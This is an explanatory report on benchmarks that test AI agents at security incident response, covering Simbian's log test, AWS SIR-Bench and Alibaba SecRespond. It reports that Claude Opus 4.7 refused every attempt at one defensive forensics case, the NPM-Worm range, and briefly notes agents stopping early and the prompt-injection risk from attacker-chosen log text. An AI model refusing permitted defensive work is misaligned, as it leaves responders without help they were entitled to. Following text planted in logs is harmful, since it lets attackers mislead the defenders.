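Chona and colleagues used Sigma rules, a public format in which defenders describe suspicious log entries, to decide which events count as malicious. They sorted these events by the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour. A tactic is the attacker's goal at that point, such as stealing passwords or keeping access. To pass, a model must find at least half of the malicious events in every tactic, a threshold the researchers call the minimum for unsupervised use.

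No model passed. Chona and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 3.8% of the malicious events on average and reached the 50% mark in 5 of 13 tactics. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 didn't reach it in any. Simbian then extended the test to 11 models and over 880 runs. In those runs, Claude Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the events at $17.98 a run, GPT-5 found 2.24% at $1.07, and Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% at $0.19.

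Simbian's press release gave a much higher figure, reporting that Claude Opus 4.6 found on average 46% of the attack evidence per tactic, compared with 17% for GPT-5. Both kinds of figure can be right, because an average over tactics gives a tactic with three events as much weight as one with three thousand.

### How flagged events become a score

Suppose the freight company's logs contain 100,000 records, of which 100 are malicious. Two concern the login with the stolen password, four concern the new administrator account and the scheduled task, and 94 show the attacker packing and copying files. A cautious agent flags only the events it classifies as malicious with high confidence. A broad one flags 1,500 records, covering all activity on the file server between 2 and 4 a.m. and all of the clerk's logins.

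| | Malicious events | Cautious agent | Broad agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | 2 | 1 found | 2 found |
| Persistence | 4 | 3 found | 4 found |
| Copying files | 94 | 5 found | 90 found |
| Wrong flags | | 1 | 1,404 |
| Share of all malicious events found | | 9% | 96% |
| Average share per tactic | | 43% | 99% |
| Share of flags that are right | | 90% | 6% |

An agent's recall is the share of malicious events it finds. The cautious agent's recall is 9% overall but 43% when averaged over the tactics, a gap like the one in Claude Opus 4.6's results. It fails Simbian's pass mark because it found only 5% of the file copying. The broad agent passes easily because the mark sets a minimum recall but doesn't limit wrong flags. But an analyst who spent 20 seconds on each of the broad agent's flags would need over eight hours to check them all.

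Most responders would probably prefer the cautious agent's list. Five of the 94 copying records are enough to show that files left the organization, and the analyst can find the rest with one search. This is a reason not to conclude from the 3.8% figure that the model's work was 96% useless. But if the one persistence event missing from the list is the scheduled task, the list isn't enough for the clean-up.

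An agent can move between these extremes by flagging more or fewer doubtful events, but this usually improves one figure and worsens the other. To improve both, it has to judge individual events better. Testing that judgement requires harmless activity that looks suspicious. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) includes five scenarios with such activity, built from a large public set of audit logs.

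### Doubts about the low scores

Simbian has an obvious interest in the result. In its press release, the company argues that models need a sophisticated harness, which it sells, and says its own product reaches 95% accuracy at customers' sites. That figure comes from different data, so it can't be compared with the 3.8%. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If 95 out of 100 alerts are harmless, a program that dismisses every alert is 95% accurate. The benchmark is more credible, because it scores flags against fixed labels and Chona and colleagues offer the full material on request. Still, the company chose the query limit, the pass mark and the simple harness, and it stood to benefit from choices that made the test harder.

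Scoring by exact time is one such demanding choice. The researchers who worked with the public audit logs found that the times in the official attack notes often differed from those in the logs by several seconds. Simbian applies rules to the logs, which should avoid this problem, but an agent then gets no credit for spotting a malicious event that the rules miss.

A better harness would almost certainly raise the scores, though it is less clear by how much. Black Hat MEA reports that some models treated the task as finished before using all 50 queries. A harness that tells the agent to keep going, or makes it check each tactic in turn, could prevent some of these early stops. In Jajodia and colleagues' exercises, adding a step that summarised long tool outputs raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on network traffic from 48% to 69%. GPT-5 gained only six points from the same step, and scored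 slightly higher on malware without it.

Simbian's task is also harder than the start of a typical response. It is threat hunting, which means searching for attackers without a specific alert, whereas the freight company's analyst has an alert about a particular server. Her position is therefore closer to the guided tests, provided that the agent investigates further and doesn't just repeat the alert, a failure that Amazon's SIR-Bench tests for. Later in the night, once she has followed every lead from the alert, she has to find out whether the attacker left anything else on any other machine. Nobody can tell her where to look, and an agent that stops early would wrongly reassure her just before she starts the clean-up.

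Simbian's results are also dated, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 both have several successors. Scores on guided tests have risen fast. The best score on Wu and colleagues' questions rose from 36.8% with o4-mini to 60.6% with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about seven months later. Current models may do far better on the raw logs too. Researchers could test this, and measure how much the guidance helps, by running one current model on the same campaigns with only the briefing, then with a single alert to start from, and then with a full list of questions.

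## Investigating cloud alerts: Amazon's SIR-Bench

It is much easier to investigate an attack starting from an alert than from 100,000 unlabelled log records. Researchers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers and storage, built SIR-Bench to test how well an AI agent investigates alerts from cloud systems. Their own agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks, far more than any model managed on Simbian's raw logs.

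### Replaying past incidents

The researchers started with 129 patterns from anonymised incidents. Their software, Once Upon A Threat, replayed these patterns in controlled cloud environments, so the logs record real AWS activity rather than being invented text. This produced 794 cases: 475 real attacks and 319 false alarms. There are about six cases per pattern, and these presumably resemble each other, so the test is less varied than its size suggests.

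Security engineers validated the ground truth, which is the right verdict for each case and the findings a good investigation should reach. This is easier for a replayed attack than for a real one because the team knows what it ran.

Suppose the freight company keeps its booking system on AWS, and the attacker found an access key (a password for programs) on the file server. An alert fires because somebody used the key from an unfamiliar address. An agent could correctly call this a real attack but only repeat the alert as its reason, which would teach the analyst nothing. AWS's researchers call this alert parroting. A useful investigation would find that the attacker had used the key to create a second user and copy the customer database. SIR-Bench therefore counts new findings, those that aren't in the alert, separately from the rest.

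*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a test from the company Legion Security, deals with the same problem by putting less information in the alert. One alert gives little more than an employee's email address, a time and the fact that a message looked suspicious, so an agent that only repeats it has obviously found nothing. SIR-Bench's method has the advantage of also working with detailed alerts, which are common in practice.

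AWS's researchers count findings by comparing each expected finding with every claim in the agent's report, using a measure of shared wording called ROUGE-L. It is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. The score is usually twice the length of that series divided by the total number of words in both texts. A score above 0.42 counts as a match. The researchers chose this threshold because it agreed best with human judgements, at 91.3%. They had first tried using a language model to match findings, but people often disagreed with its decisions.

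Shared wording is a rough measure of whether two findings mean the same thing. If the expected finding is "Attacker created user backup2 with administrator rights", the false claim "Attacker deleted user backup2 with administrator rights" scores 0.86 and counts as a match. "backup2 is a new account that can do everything" is correct but scores 0.13. The agreement with human judgements suggests that such errors are uncommon, but they could make the results too high or too low.

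A model judge separately checks whether the evidence supports the verdict. It assumes that no attack happened until the agent produces concrete evidence of one, which stops an agent from getting credit for a lucky guess. The judge may accept a correct dismissal with less evidence, since the dismissal matches that assumption.

### Attacks caught and false alarms dismissed

The agent caught about 461 of the 475 attacks. It correctly dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms and treated the other 85 or so as attacks. The 73.4% figure is somewhat uncertain, because the dismissal rates for the different types of alert average about 69%.

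The researchers also report a score of 0.942 that combines the two rates, but their printed formula gives about 0.75. It gives the reported figure only if the two rates are swapped in the denominator, so this is probably a misprint. Anyone reusing the formula should correct it, because the printed version mostly rewards dismissing false alarms, while the corrected version mostly rewards catching attacks.

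AWS's researchers say that human analysts catch 85 to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70 to 80% of false alarms. On those figures, the agent is better than analysts at catching attacks and equals them at dismissing false alarms. But the human figures come from operational data. Analysts weren't given the 794 cases, and their own cases may have been harder or easier. Operational data can also overstate analysts' accuracy, because when an analyst dismisses a real attack and nobody ever discovers it, the records show a correct dismissal.

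Other measurements of human triage differ considerably. In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) tested ten interns working as junior analysts at a commercial security operations centre in the Netherlands. The alerts came from a customer's network and from attacks that the researchers had added. Five analysts followed a step-by-step procedure and judged 88.6% of the attack alerts correctly, while the five who worked as usual judged 65.9% correctly. Both groups judged 94.6% of the harmless alerts correctly.

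These analysts missed more attacks than AWS's range would suggest, but raised far fewer false alarms. Individuals also varied widely. Among those without the procedure, the weakest analyst recognised 3 of 8 attack alerts and the strongest 8 of 9. The experiment was small, and the first five recruits all got the procedure, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, it shows how much a human baseline depends on which people the researchers choose and how they work. Testing whether AWS's agent is better than an analyst would require giving both the same cases, as the Cloud Security Alliance did when it gave the same two alerts to people with and without AI.

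### When real attacks are rare

Real attacks make up 60% of the cases in SIR-Bench. The share is much lower in ordinary work, so an alarm from the agent is less likely to be correct there. The table applies the same two rates to the benchmark and to 1,000 alerts that include 10 real attacks.

| | SIR-Bench | 1,000 ordinary alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 475 | 10 |
| Real attacks caught | 461 | about 10 |
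| False alarms raised | 85 | about 263 |
| Share of the agent's alarms that are real | 84% | under 4% |

The agent performs equally well in both columns. The second has more false alarms because it contains 990 harmless alerts, and the agent wrongly flags 26.6% of them, or about 263. If the true dismissal rate is 69%, false alarms rise to about 307.

People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to computer security. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, just two thirds of its alarms would be real. He concluded that the false-alarm rate, more than the detection rate, limits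 how useful a detector can be. The same holds for AWS's agent. If it caught every attack, the share of its alarms that are real would rise only from 3.6% to 3.7%. Halving its false alarms would raise that share to 6.9%.

Real attacks may be even rarer than one per 100 alerts. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied four years of network alerts at a US supercomputing centre. Its nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. Another 49% were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the monitoring software correctly detected activity that had a legitimate explanation. An agent can't dismiss these reliably unless it knows what is normal for the organisation.

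At that rate, AWS's agent would raise over 6,000 false alarms on the centre's quietest days. A company would therefore need to filter the alerts first, as AWS does for customers of its incident-response service. AWS says that automatic triage removes over 99% of the findings from monitoring tools before the service opens any cases. Suppose a customer has 100,000 findings, 10 of them from real attacks, which is the supercomputing centre's rate. If the filter removes exactly 99% of the findings but keeps all 10 from real attacks, the agent gets 1,000 cases, including those 10, as in the table.

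SIR-Bench's results don't show how many real attacks such a filter would discard. If it discarded one in ten, the filter and the agent together would catch about 87% of attacks, and even a perfect agent couldn't raise that above 90%. The filter also presumably removes the most obvious false alarms, so the remaining ones could be harder to dismiss than those in the benchmark.

Even with 263 false alarms, the agent could save a lot of work. Kersten and colleagues estimated that a junior analyst needs about 10 minutes per alert. Checking all 1,000 would take 167 hours, while checking only the agent's 273 alarms would take about 46. But the agent would miss a real attack in roughly every 3,400 alerts. Missing an alert doesn't always mean missing the attack. One break-in at the supercomputing centre set off more than 1,000 alerts, most of them about the compromised server trying to log in to other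 machines. However, network alerts didn't reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues investigated, and an agent that only responds to alerts can't help with those.

The agent's design strongly affects both kinds of error. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the same 1,247 alerts under different agent designs. Five common designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, but only 30.3% when at least one search found some. Asking the model to review its own verdict made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

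The researchers then built a sixth design, in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. The design can close an alert only if it has evidence of a harmless explanation or has completed a sufficiently thorough search. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly flagged about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. Most of the improvement probably doesn't come from the debate, since the first agent alone caught as many attacks as the full design on a sample of 300 alerts, though it raised a few more false alarms. Qwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model small enough to run on modest hardware, matched GPT-4.1 on that sample.

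The false-alarm rate was about 1%, far below AWS's 26.6%, but these alerts were easier to tell apart. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Flagging every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. Comparing the six designs is more informative than the final score, because they all used the same model on the same alerts.

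### How much of the attack the agent uncovers

Once a company knows that an attacker is inside, alerts from the affected systems are much more likely to be real. False alarms then matter less, and the responder mainly needs to know what else the attacker did, so SIR-Bench's count of new findings is the better guide. The agent made an average of 5.67 new findings per case and recovered 41.9% of those that the engineers expected. If both figures cover the same cases, each attack had 13 or 14 new findings to make on average, and the agent missed about 8.

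The results vary by type of attack:

| | Unauthorised access | Password guessing | Misconfiguration | Malicious files | Published overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected new findings recovered | 41.9% | 35.7% | 25.2% | 18.0% | 41.9% |
| Cases with 3 or more new findings | 75.0% | 75.6% | 54.9% | 42.6% | 64.6% |
| Cases with 5 or more | 61.2% | 42.2% | 37.8% | 7.4% | 68.4% |
| Cases with 7 or more | 47.9% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 1.9% | 47.4% |

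The overall figures in the last column can't be right. They show a larger share of cases with at least five new findings than with at least three, but every case with five also has three. The overall share with at least five is also higher than the share for any single type of attack. The overall 41.9% equals the best result in its row, although the agent did worse on the other three types. If the figures for the individual types are correct, the true overall figure in that row is below 41.9%.

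The agent did worst on malicious files because it relied on CloudTrail, which records requests to AWS's services, such as creating a user or starting a server. CloudTrail doesn't record which programs run on a server or which files change there. The agent could learn from it that someone had used the freight company's stolen key to create a user, but could not find a scheduled task there. The 18.0% therefore reflects both evidence the agent overlooked and evidence it could not see.

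*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) avoids this by counting only attacker actions that the available logs can prove. Eleven models still retrieved enough evidence to prove just 44.3% of these actions on average, and cited enough in their reports to prove 25.0%. They often had the proof in their search results but left it out of the report, where a responder would need it.

SIR-Bench's measure of recovered findings also doesn't count wrong ones. Amouyal and colleagues did count them, in simulated companies full of harmless activity that looked suspicious, such as logins by travelling employees. Their agents found 82 to 88% of the addresses, domains and other technical traces that belonged to the attack, but 28 to 39% of the traces they listed didn't belong to it. Tripling the suspicious-looking activity hardly changed this for the one agent design tested that way, so that activity was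 probably not the main cause of the errors. Blocking every address on such a list might cut off a supplier, and checking each one first would take up some of the time the agent saved.

### One agent, on Amazon's own ground

AWS's researchers tested a single agent that they built, and they describe its model only as a frontier model. They didn't run any public models on the same cases, so the results can't show how much of the agent's performance came from its model and how much from AWS's knowledge of its own logs, or whether a company could expect similar results from a model it already uses. The agent used every expected tool in every investigation, so tool choice did not limit its performance.

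The cases are also modeled only on incidents that somebody noticed, and a replayed attacker doesn't change plans when the investigation gets close. The researchers leave for future work any tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text to mislead the model. This is a real risk for an agent that reads logs, because attackers choose some of the text in them, such as the names of resources they create.

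The agent closely resembles a product that AWS (2025) launched that November. Both search CloudTrail, the records of users and their permissions, the list of rented servers, and the customer's bill, where a sudden jump can reveal that an attacker is running machines at the customer's expense. SIR-Bench's first author, Daniel Begimher, also wrote the AWS post announcing the product. In his example, a customer finds that an access key has leaked onto a public website. The product asks when the key leaked and whether the customer has replaced it, then searches the logs and produces a timeline within minutes. Begimher contrasts this with an hour of manual work, but gives no measurements.

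In that example, the customer still has to delete the key, remove any new accounts and shut down the attacker's machines. SIR-Bench doesn't test these steps, so a high score doesn't show whether an agent's advice would get the attacker out. It also doesn't test the search for traces inside a server, which is where Alibaba's SecRespond begins.

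## Examining a hacked server: Alibaba's SecRespond

Many of the changes an attacker makes to a server never appear in the logs that a security team collects. For example, a command added to a start-up file does nothing until the file next runs, so somebody has to search the server's disk to find it. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) tests how well models do this. It also requires them to write a plan for repairing the server, which SIR-Bench and the log tests don't. Alibaba, a Chinese company that rents out cloud servers and makes the Qwen models, released the test in July 2026.

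### The disk, the alerts and the reports

The model gets a read-only copy of one server's disk, taken after the attack. It also gets lists of alerts about suspicious activity, known flaws in installed programs, and unsafe settings such as weak passwords, all reported by the server's security software. Some of these lists are empty. The model works as an agent on a separate machine, where it can open and search any file on the disk. It has to write a timeline of its work, an account of the intrusion, a report on software flaws, a report on unsafe settings, and a repair plan with the most urgent steps first.

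SecRespond has 10 cases, which Wang and colleagues call ranges, on eight Linux and two Windows servers. For each one, the researchers set up a cloud server with a real weakness, attacked it over the network and copied its disk. To keep the mix of attacks realistic, they first studied 372 cloud servers that real attackers had compromised. On all eight Linux servers, the attacker ends up running a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's computing power to earn cryptocurrency.

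Only 30 to 40% of the attacker's actions trigger an alert. The rest leave traces on the disk that the security software doesn't report, so a model that only explains the alerts will miss most of the attack. AWS's researchers handled the same problem by counting findings that weren't in the alert.

### Points for finding and points for fixing

The scoring uses 280 checkpoints, between 20 and 45 per range. Each checkpoint is something a good response would find or fix, such as a malicious file or a weak password. The detection score is out of 3, with one point each for noticing the problem, citing specific evidence and linking the problem to the right cause. The planning score is out of 2, with one point for a correct fix and one for completeness, which includes checking that the fix worked and dealing with side effects. Some checkpoints have only one of the two scores.

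If the freight company's file server were one of the ranges, a report could earn all 3 detection points by naming the attacker's scheduled task, giving its location on the disk, and connecting it to the break-in. A plan only to delete the task would earn 1 of the 2 planning points. It could earn the other by also including steps to keep a copy as evidence, restart the server to confirm that the task is gone, and check that staff can still open their files.

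A model that reports a file or flaw that doesn't exist loses all its detection points for that checkpoint. A fix that could destroy data or interrupt a service earns no points unless the plan includes a warning about the risk.

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro score every report separately. The researchers average the three scores for each checkpoint, then average over the checkpoints in each range, and finally over the ranges.

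### A cryptominer with three ways back

The SSH-Miner range is the easiest to follow. Its Linux server accepts remote logins, and the main administrator account has a weak password. The attacker uses a tool called Hydra to try passwords one after another until one works, then installs a cryptominer.

The attacker also sets up three ways to keep access to the server: a scheduled task, a background service with the harmless-sounding name "system-update-helper", and a change to .bashrc, a file of commands that runs whenever the administrator opens a command line. Finally, the attacker clears the login log.

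The model gets five alerts, about the guessed password, the cryptominer, its connection to the internet, the scheduled task, and a change to the programs that start automatically. These are enough to reconstruct much of the attack. All 23 models found the cryptominer, the scheduled task and the fake service, and worked out how the attacker had got in. But 15 got no points for finding the change to .bashrc.

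| | Opus 4.7: detection (of 3) | Opus 4.7: planning (of 2) | GLM-5.1: detection | GLM-5.1: planning | GPT-5.5: detection | GPT-5.5: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cryptominer | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| Scheduled task | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| Fake service | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| Change to .bashrc | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
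| Traces of Hydra | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Restarting services and checking them | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

A company that followed the plan from GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, would stop the cryptominer and remove the fake service. The attacker's commands in .bashrc would still run the next time the administrator logged in.

One checkpoint tests how thoroughly a model searches the whole server for persistence mechanisms, and no model scored more than 0.67 out of 3. Wang and colleagues conclude that models follow the clues they get and rarely search the rest of the system.

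Models also find some things that no alert covers. On the Redis-RCE range, named after the database program that let the attacker in, the only two alerts were about the attacker's remote connection. Most models still found a malicious start-up script and a login key that the attacker had added. The key was part of the break-in, so a model tracing the attacker's route would come across it. On the Log4j-RCE range, the attacker added a similar key only after getting in, and every model outside OpenAI's GPT series missed it. Models seem to follow the attacker's route even where there are no alerts, but to miss things that are not on that route.

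### Results for 23 models

The table shows the highest-scoring model from each of the eight developers, along with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Detection | Planning | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine ranges) | 79.0% | 65.7% | $8.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% | $5.42 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% | $0.88 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 75.6% | 58.8% | $0.31 |
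| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.2% | 53.4% | $0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 72.5% | 40.7% | $38.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% | $4.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% | $3.48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 62.1% | 50.7% | $0.23 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 60.1% | 40.0% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 32.9% | $0.73 |

Every model scored lower on planning than on detection, by between 8.5 percentage points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 34.7 (GPT-5.5). No model fully solved any range. GLM-5.1 came closest, scoring 91.2% on detection and 86.0% on planning for a server where the attacker had escaped from a container, a sealed-off environment for running a program.

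More expensive models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 Pro cost over 100 times as much per run as Qwen3.7 Plus and did worse on both scores. More searching didn't reliably help either, as Kassianik and colleagues had found with DeepSeek v4 Flash. DeepSeek V3.2 took the most steps, averaging 47 per run compared with 18 for GLM-5.1, but scored only 59.2% on detection.

The researchers also sorted the checkpoints into five categories and compared the models with a conventional scanner, which looks for known malware, outdated programs and unsafe settings but doesn't suggest repairs.

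| Category | Scanner: detection | Average of 23 models: detection | Average of 23 models: planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs, files and addresses | 43.6% | 75.4% | 46.7% |
| Persistence mechanisms | 2.1% | 58.8% | 36.7% |
| Unsafe settings | 20.7% | 69.1% | 55.3% |
| Software flaws | 50.0% | 63.3% | 50.7% |
| Quality of investigation and response | | 59.9% | 31.8% |

Persistence mechanisms have the lowest average detection score, but the models still found far more of them than the scanner did. A company that relies on such a scanner could learn a lot from a model that costs less than a dollar per server. The models' value to an experienced responder is less clear, because the researchers didn't give the same disks to people.

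### Why the repair plans fall short

Some of the gap between detection and planning comes from missed evidence, since a model can't plan to remove something it never found. None of the 15 models that missed the change to .bashrc got any points for repairing it.

Planning scores were low even for problems the models found. All 23 models earned full detection points for SSH-Miner's scheduled task, yet their plans for removing it averaged 1.07 out of 2. Just two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7 Max, got full planning points. Wang and colleagues report that most plans start with a correct step, such as stopping a malicious program or deleting a file, but leave out follow-up work like replacing stolen passwords, blocking the attacker's connections or checking that the business's own software still runs.

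The plans' omissions can matter more than the steps they include. On one Windows server, the attacker guessed a helpdesk worker's weak password, then took full control through a service that ordinary users shouldn't be able to change. The security software raised alerts only about the later stages. Nearly every model found the attacker's own service and scheduled task, but most missed how the attacker got in. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed fixing both the weak password and the vulnerable service's permissions. Under any other model's plan, the attacker could log in again with the same password even after losing every foothold.

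The second Windows server has a backdoor in its database. The models usually found it, but their plans for removing it scored close to zero.

The instructions may partly explain this. On the Linux ranges, the model must write a structured plan in order of priority and back up or quarantine evidence instead of deleting it. The instructions don't mention checking that a fix worked or considering its side effects, although the completeness point depends on both. A responder who wanted the model to do these things could ask for them.

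Wang and colleagues tested something similar by giving some models a written procedure. The procedure describes how professional responders investigate and organise repairs, with templates for the reports and the plan, but contains no answers for particular ranges. With it, GPT-5.4's planning score on SSH-Miner rose from 26% to 83%. On persistence mechanisms, Claude Opus 4.7's detection score rose from 68% to 88% and its planning score from 49% to 75%.

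These gains are large enough that a security team should probably write such a procedure before an incident. But they may overstate the benefit in real incidents. The procedure comes from a commercial incident-response product, and if its developers share the checkpoint writers' idea of a good plan, models partly learn from it what scores well. The procedure can also narrow a model's search. GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one range and 11 on another, probably because the model stopped once it had covered the kinds of evidence the procedure listed.

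Missing follow-up steps don't fully explain GPT-5.5's low planning score. On SSH-Miner, it got full detection points for the cryptominer but only 0.33 out of 2 for its plan to stop it. The judges award whole points, so an average of 0.33 means two of the three gave the plan zero, without even the point for a correct fix. On the Log4j-RCE range, GPT-5.5 scored 96.5% on detection, the highest detection score on any range, but only 33.3% on planning. A model this good at finding malicious programs could probably also describe how to stop one.

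The plans may have been too vague, or the judges may have penalised them for giving risky advice without a warning. The scores alone don't show which. Another reason for doubt is that GLM-5.1 beat GPT-5.2 Pro by 22 points on planning in SecRespond, even though CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found that the newer GLM-5.2 had overall capabilities similar to GPT-5.2's. GLM models may be unusually good at repair plans, but the gap could also come from how each model writes a plan when nobody specifies the details.

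Length may also affect planning scores. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on planning and generated nearly 40,000 tokens (word fragments) per run, while no other model generated more than 24,000. Longer plans have more room for the checks that earn the completeness point, but they take responders longer to read. Length isn't essential, since GLM-5.1 came third on planning with about 10,000 tokens.

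### The range that Claude Opus 4.7 refused

Claude Opus 4.7's scores cover only nine of the ten ranges because it refused every attempt at the other, NPM-Worm, and produced no report. On this server, the attacker gets a web application to install a malicious software package. The package releases a worm, a self-copying program that steals passwords and keys and inserts itself into the victim's other projects.

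Wang and colleagues disclose the refusals in a footnote and average the model's scores over the other nine ranges. Their headline figure for Claude Opus 4.7 is 72.4%, the average of its detection and planning scores. The notes published with the *SecRespond* dataset tell users not to combine the two scores, but a single figure makes the effect of the refusals easier to see. If NPM-Worm counts as zero, the average over all ten ranges is 65.1%.

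| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, refused range left out | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 67.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, refused range scored as zero | 65.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 therefore falls from first place to seventh. The change is larger on detection, where it drops to eighth, than on planning, where it drops to third.

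Leaving the range out gives a better estimate of what the model can do. The model also leads when every model's average covers only the same nine ranges, with Claude Opus 4.6 next at 67.8%, so its lead doesn't come from avoiding a hard case. Claude Opus 4.6 did attempt NPM-Worm and scored 81.5% on detection and 60.9% on planning. If the newer model had matched those scores, its combined result would still be about 72%.

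Scoring the refusals as zero is closer to what a responder would get from Claude Opus 4.7 alone. But the size of the penalty depends on how often such cases arise, and the test's designers chose to make them one range in ten. If Claude Opus 4.7 refused 6% of a team's cases and Claude Opus 4.6 refused none, their averages would be about the same. Even then, Claude Opus 4.7 would be the worse choice for a team dealing with a worm.

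A second model would remove most of the problem. GLM-5.1 scored 75.8% on detection and 60.9% on planning in the refused range. If a team used it only for that range, the two models' combined score would be 72.0%, assuming the team had GLM-5.1 ready and noticed the refusal quickly. Responders to the Hugging Face break-in made a similar switch to GLM-5.2.

The footnote doesn't give a reason for the refusals. The subject alone probably didn't cause them, since Claude Opus 4.7, as a judge, also scored other models' reports on the same worm. Judges saw only the reports and the checklist, while the investigating model had to open the attacker's files.

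### Confidence in the scores

Each model judge also scored its own reports and those of related models, which could have biased the scores. Wang and colleagues found that the GPT judge was the strictest, but no judge noticeably favoured its own family. Any two judges gave the same score on 72 to 75% of checkpoints.

On the nine ranges that Claude Opus 4.7 attempted, it finished almost 5 points ahead of GLM-5.1. The Claude judge provides only a third of each score, so its scores would have to be biased towards Opus 4.7 by about 14 points to account for the whole lead.

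A human security expert also graded ten reports on each of 60 checkpoints, without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's scores differed from the judges' by an average of 0.15 points, and the judges were slightly stricter. This is good evidence that the judges apply the checklist correctly, but one expert's grades can't show whether other responders would agree with the checklist itself. For example, the checklist deducts as much for omitting a final restart as for leaving a stolen password in use.

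All the models used the same open-source harness, OpenCode, with their default settings. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, but a model might do better in its own developer's harness. Each score is an average across judges but apparently not across repeated runs, so differences of a point or two between models may be chance.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released several successors to the models tested, but nobody appears to have published SecRespond scores for these newer models. Tests of AI models' attack skills suggest rapid progress. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range that the UK AI Security Institute had built.

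Newer models probably find more on a disk too, but their repair plans may not have improved as much. Claude Opus's planning score rose from 56.4% to 65.7% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, while GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2 Pro. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored almost 8 points lower than its predecessor.

### A disk that never changes

SecRespond covers one server at a time, so even a perfect report on the freight company's file server wouldn't show which other machines the attacker had reached. Most of the ranges also involve cryptominers, which run constantly and tend to attract attention. A spy who installs one quiet backdoor would leave fewer clues. Because the model gets only a copy of the disk, it can't examine evidence that existed only in the server's memory.

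The scores also don't show what would happen if someone carried out the plans. In the two Windows ranges, the model is warned that another agent will run its commands unattended on a working server, but the judges score only the written plan. A command that looks correct to all three judges could still fail or shut down the booking system.

On a live server, the model could try a repair and check the result, but it would also have to deal with changes as it worked. *STAIR* (2026), which proposes a system for planning incident response, points out that new evidence and the defenders' own actions keep changing both the server and what the defenders know about it. A restored service may still contain the attacker's backdoor. An attacker who notices that the cryptominer has stopped may install another, or use a stolen password before anyone changes it.

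The order of the work matters much less with a copied disk, because the model can read every file before recommending anything without giving the attacker time to do more damage. In a real incident, according to *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026), isolating a machine may take seconds and a forensic analysis several hours, and responders often have to choose between them with only partial signs of the attack.

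## Deciding when to cut off an attacker: OpenSec and cyber-range trials

Before letting an agent isolate machines or disable accounts, a security team needs to know how often the agent would cut off a machine, account or website that has no part in the attack (wrongful containment).

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests this with simulated incidents. In each one, the attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to copy it out. A language model plays the attacker, but fixed rules restrict it to moves that fit the scenario. The agent under test has 15 steps. At each step, it can search the logs, emails or alerts, isolate a machine, block a web domain, reset a user's account or submit its final report.

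The machines are only entries in a database, so nothing goes offline. But the containment score depends on what the agent does, whereas SecRespond scores written repair plans. An agent that only recommends isolating a server in its report gets no credit for containment.

### Acting at step 4 or step 11

Suppose the freight company's break-in were one of these incidents. At step 2 the agent opens the alert about the clerk's login, and at step 3 it sees in the log that the login came from a country she has never visited. It resets her account at step 4, before the attacker reaches the file server, so the contracts are safe. An agent that kept investigating until step 11 would know more, but by then the attacker would be reading the contracts.

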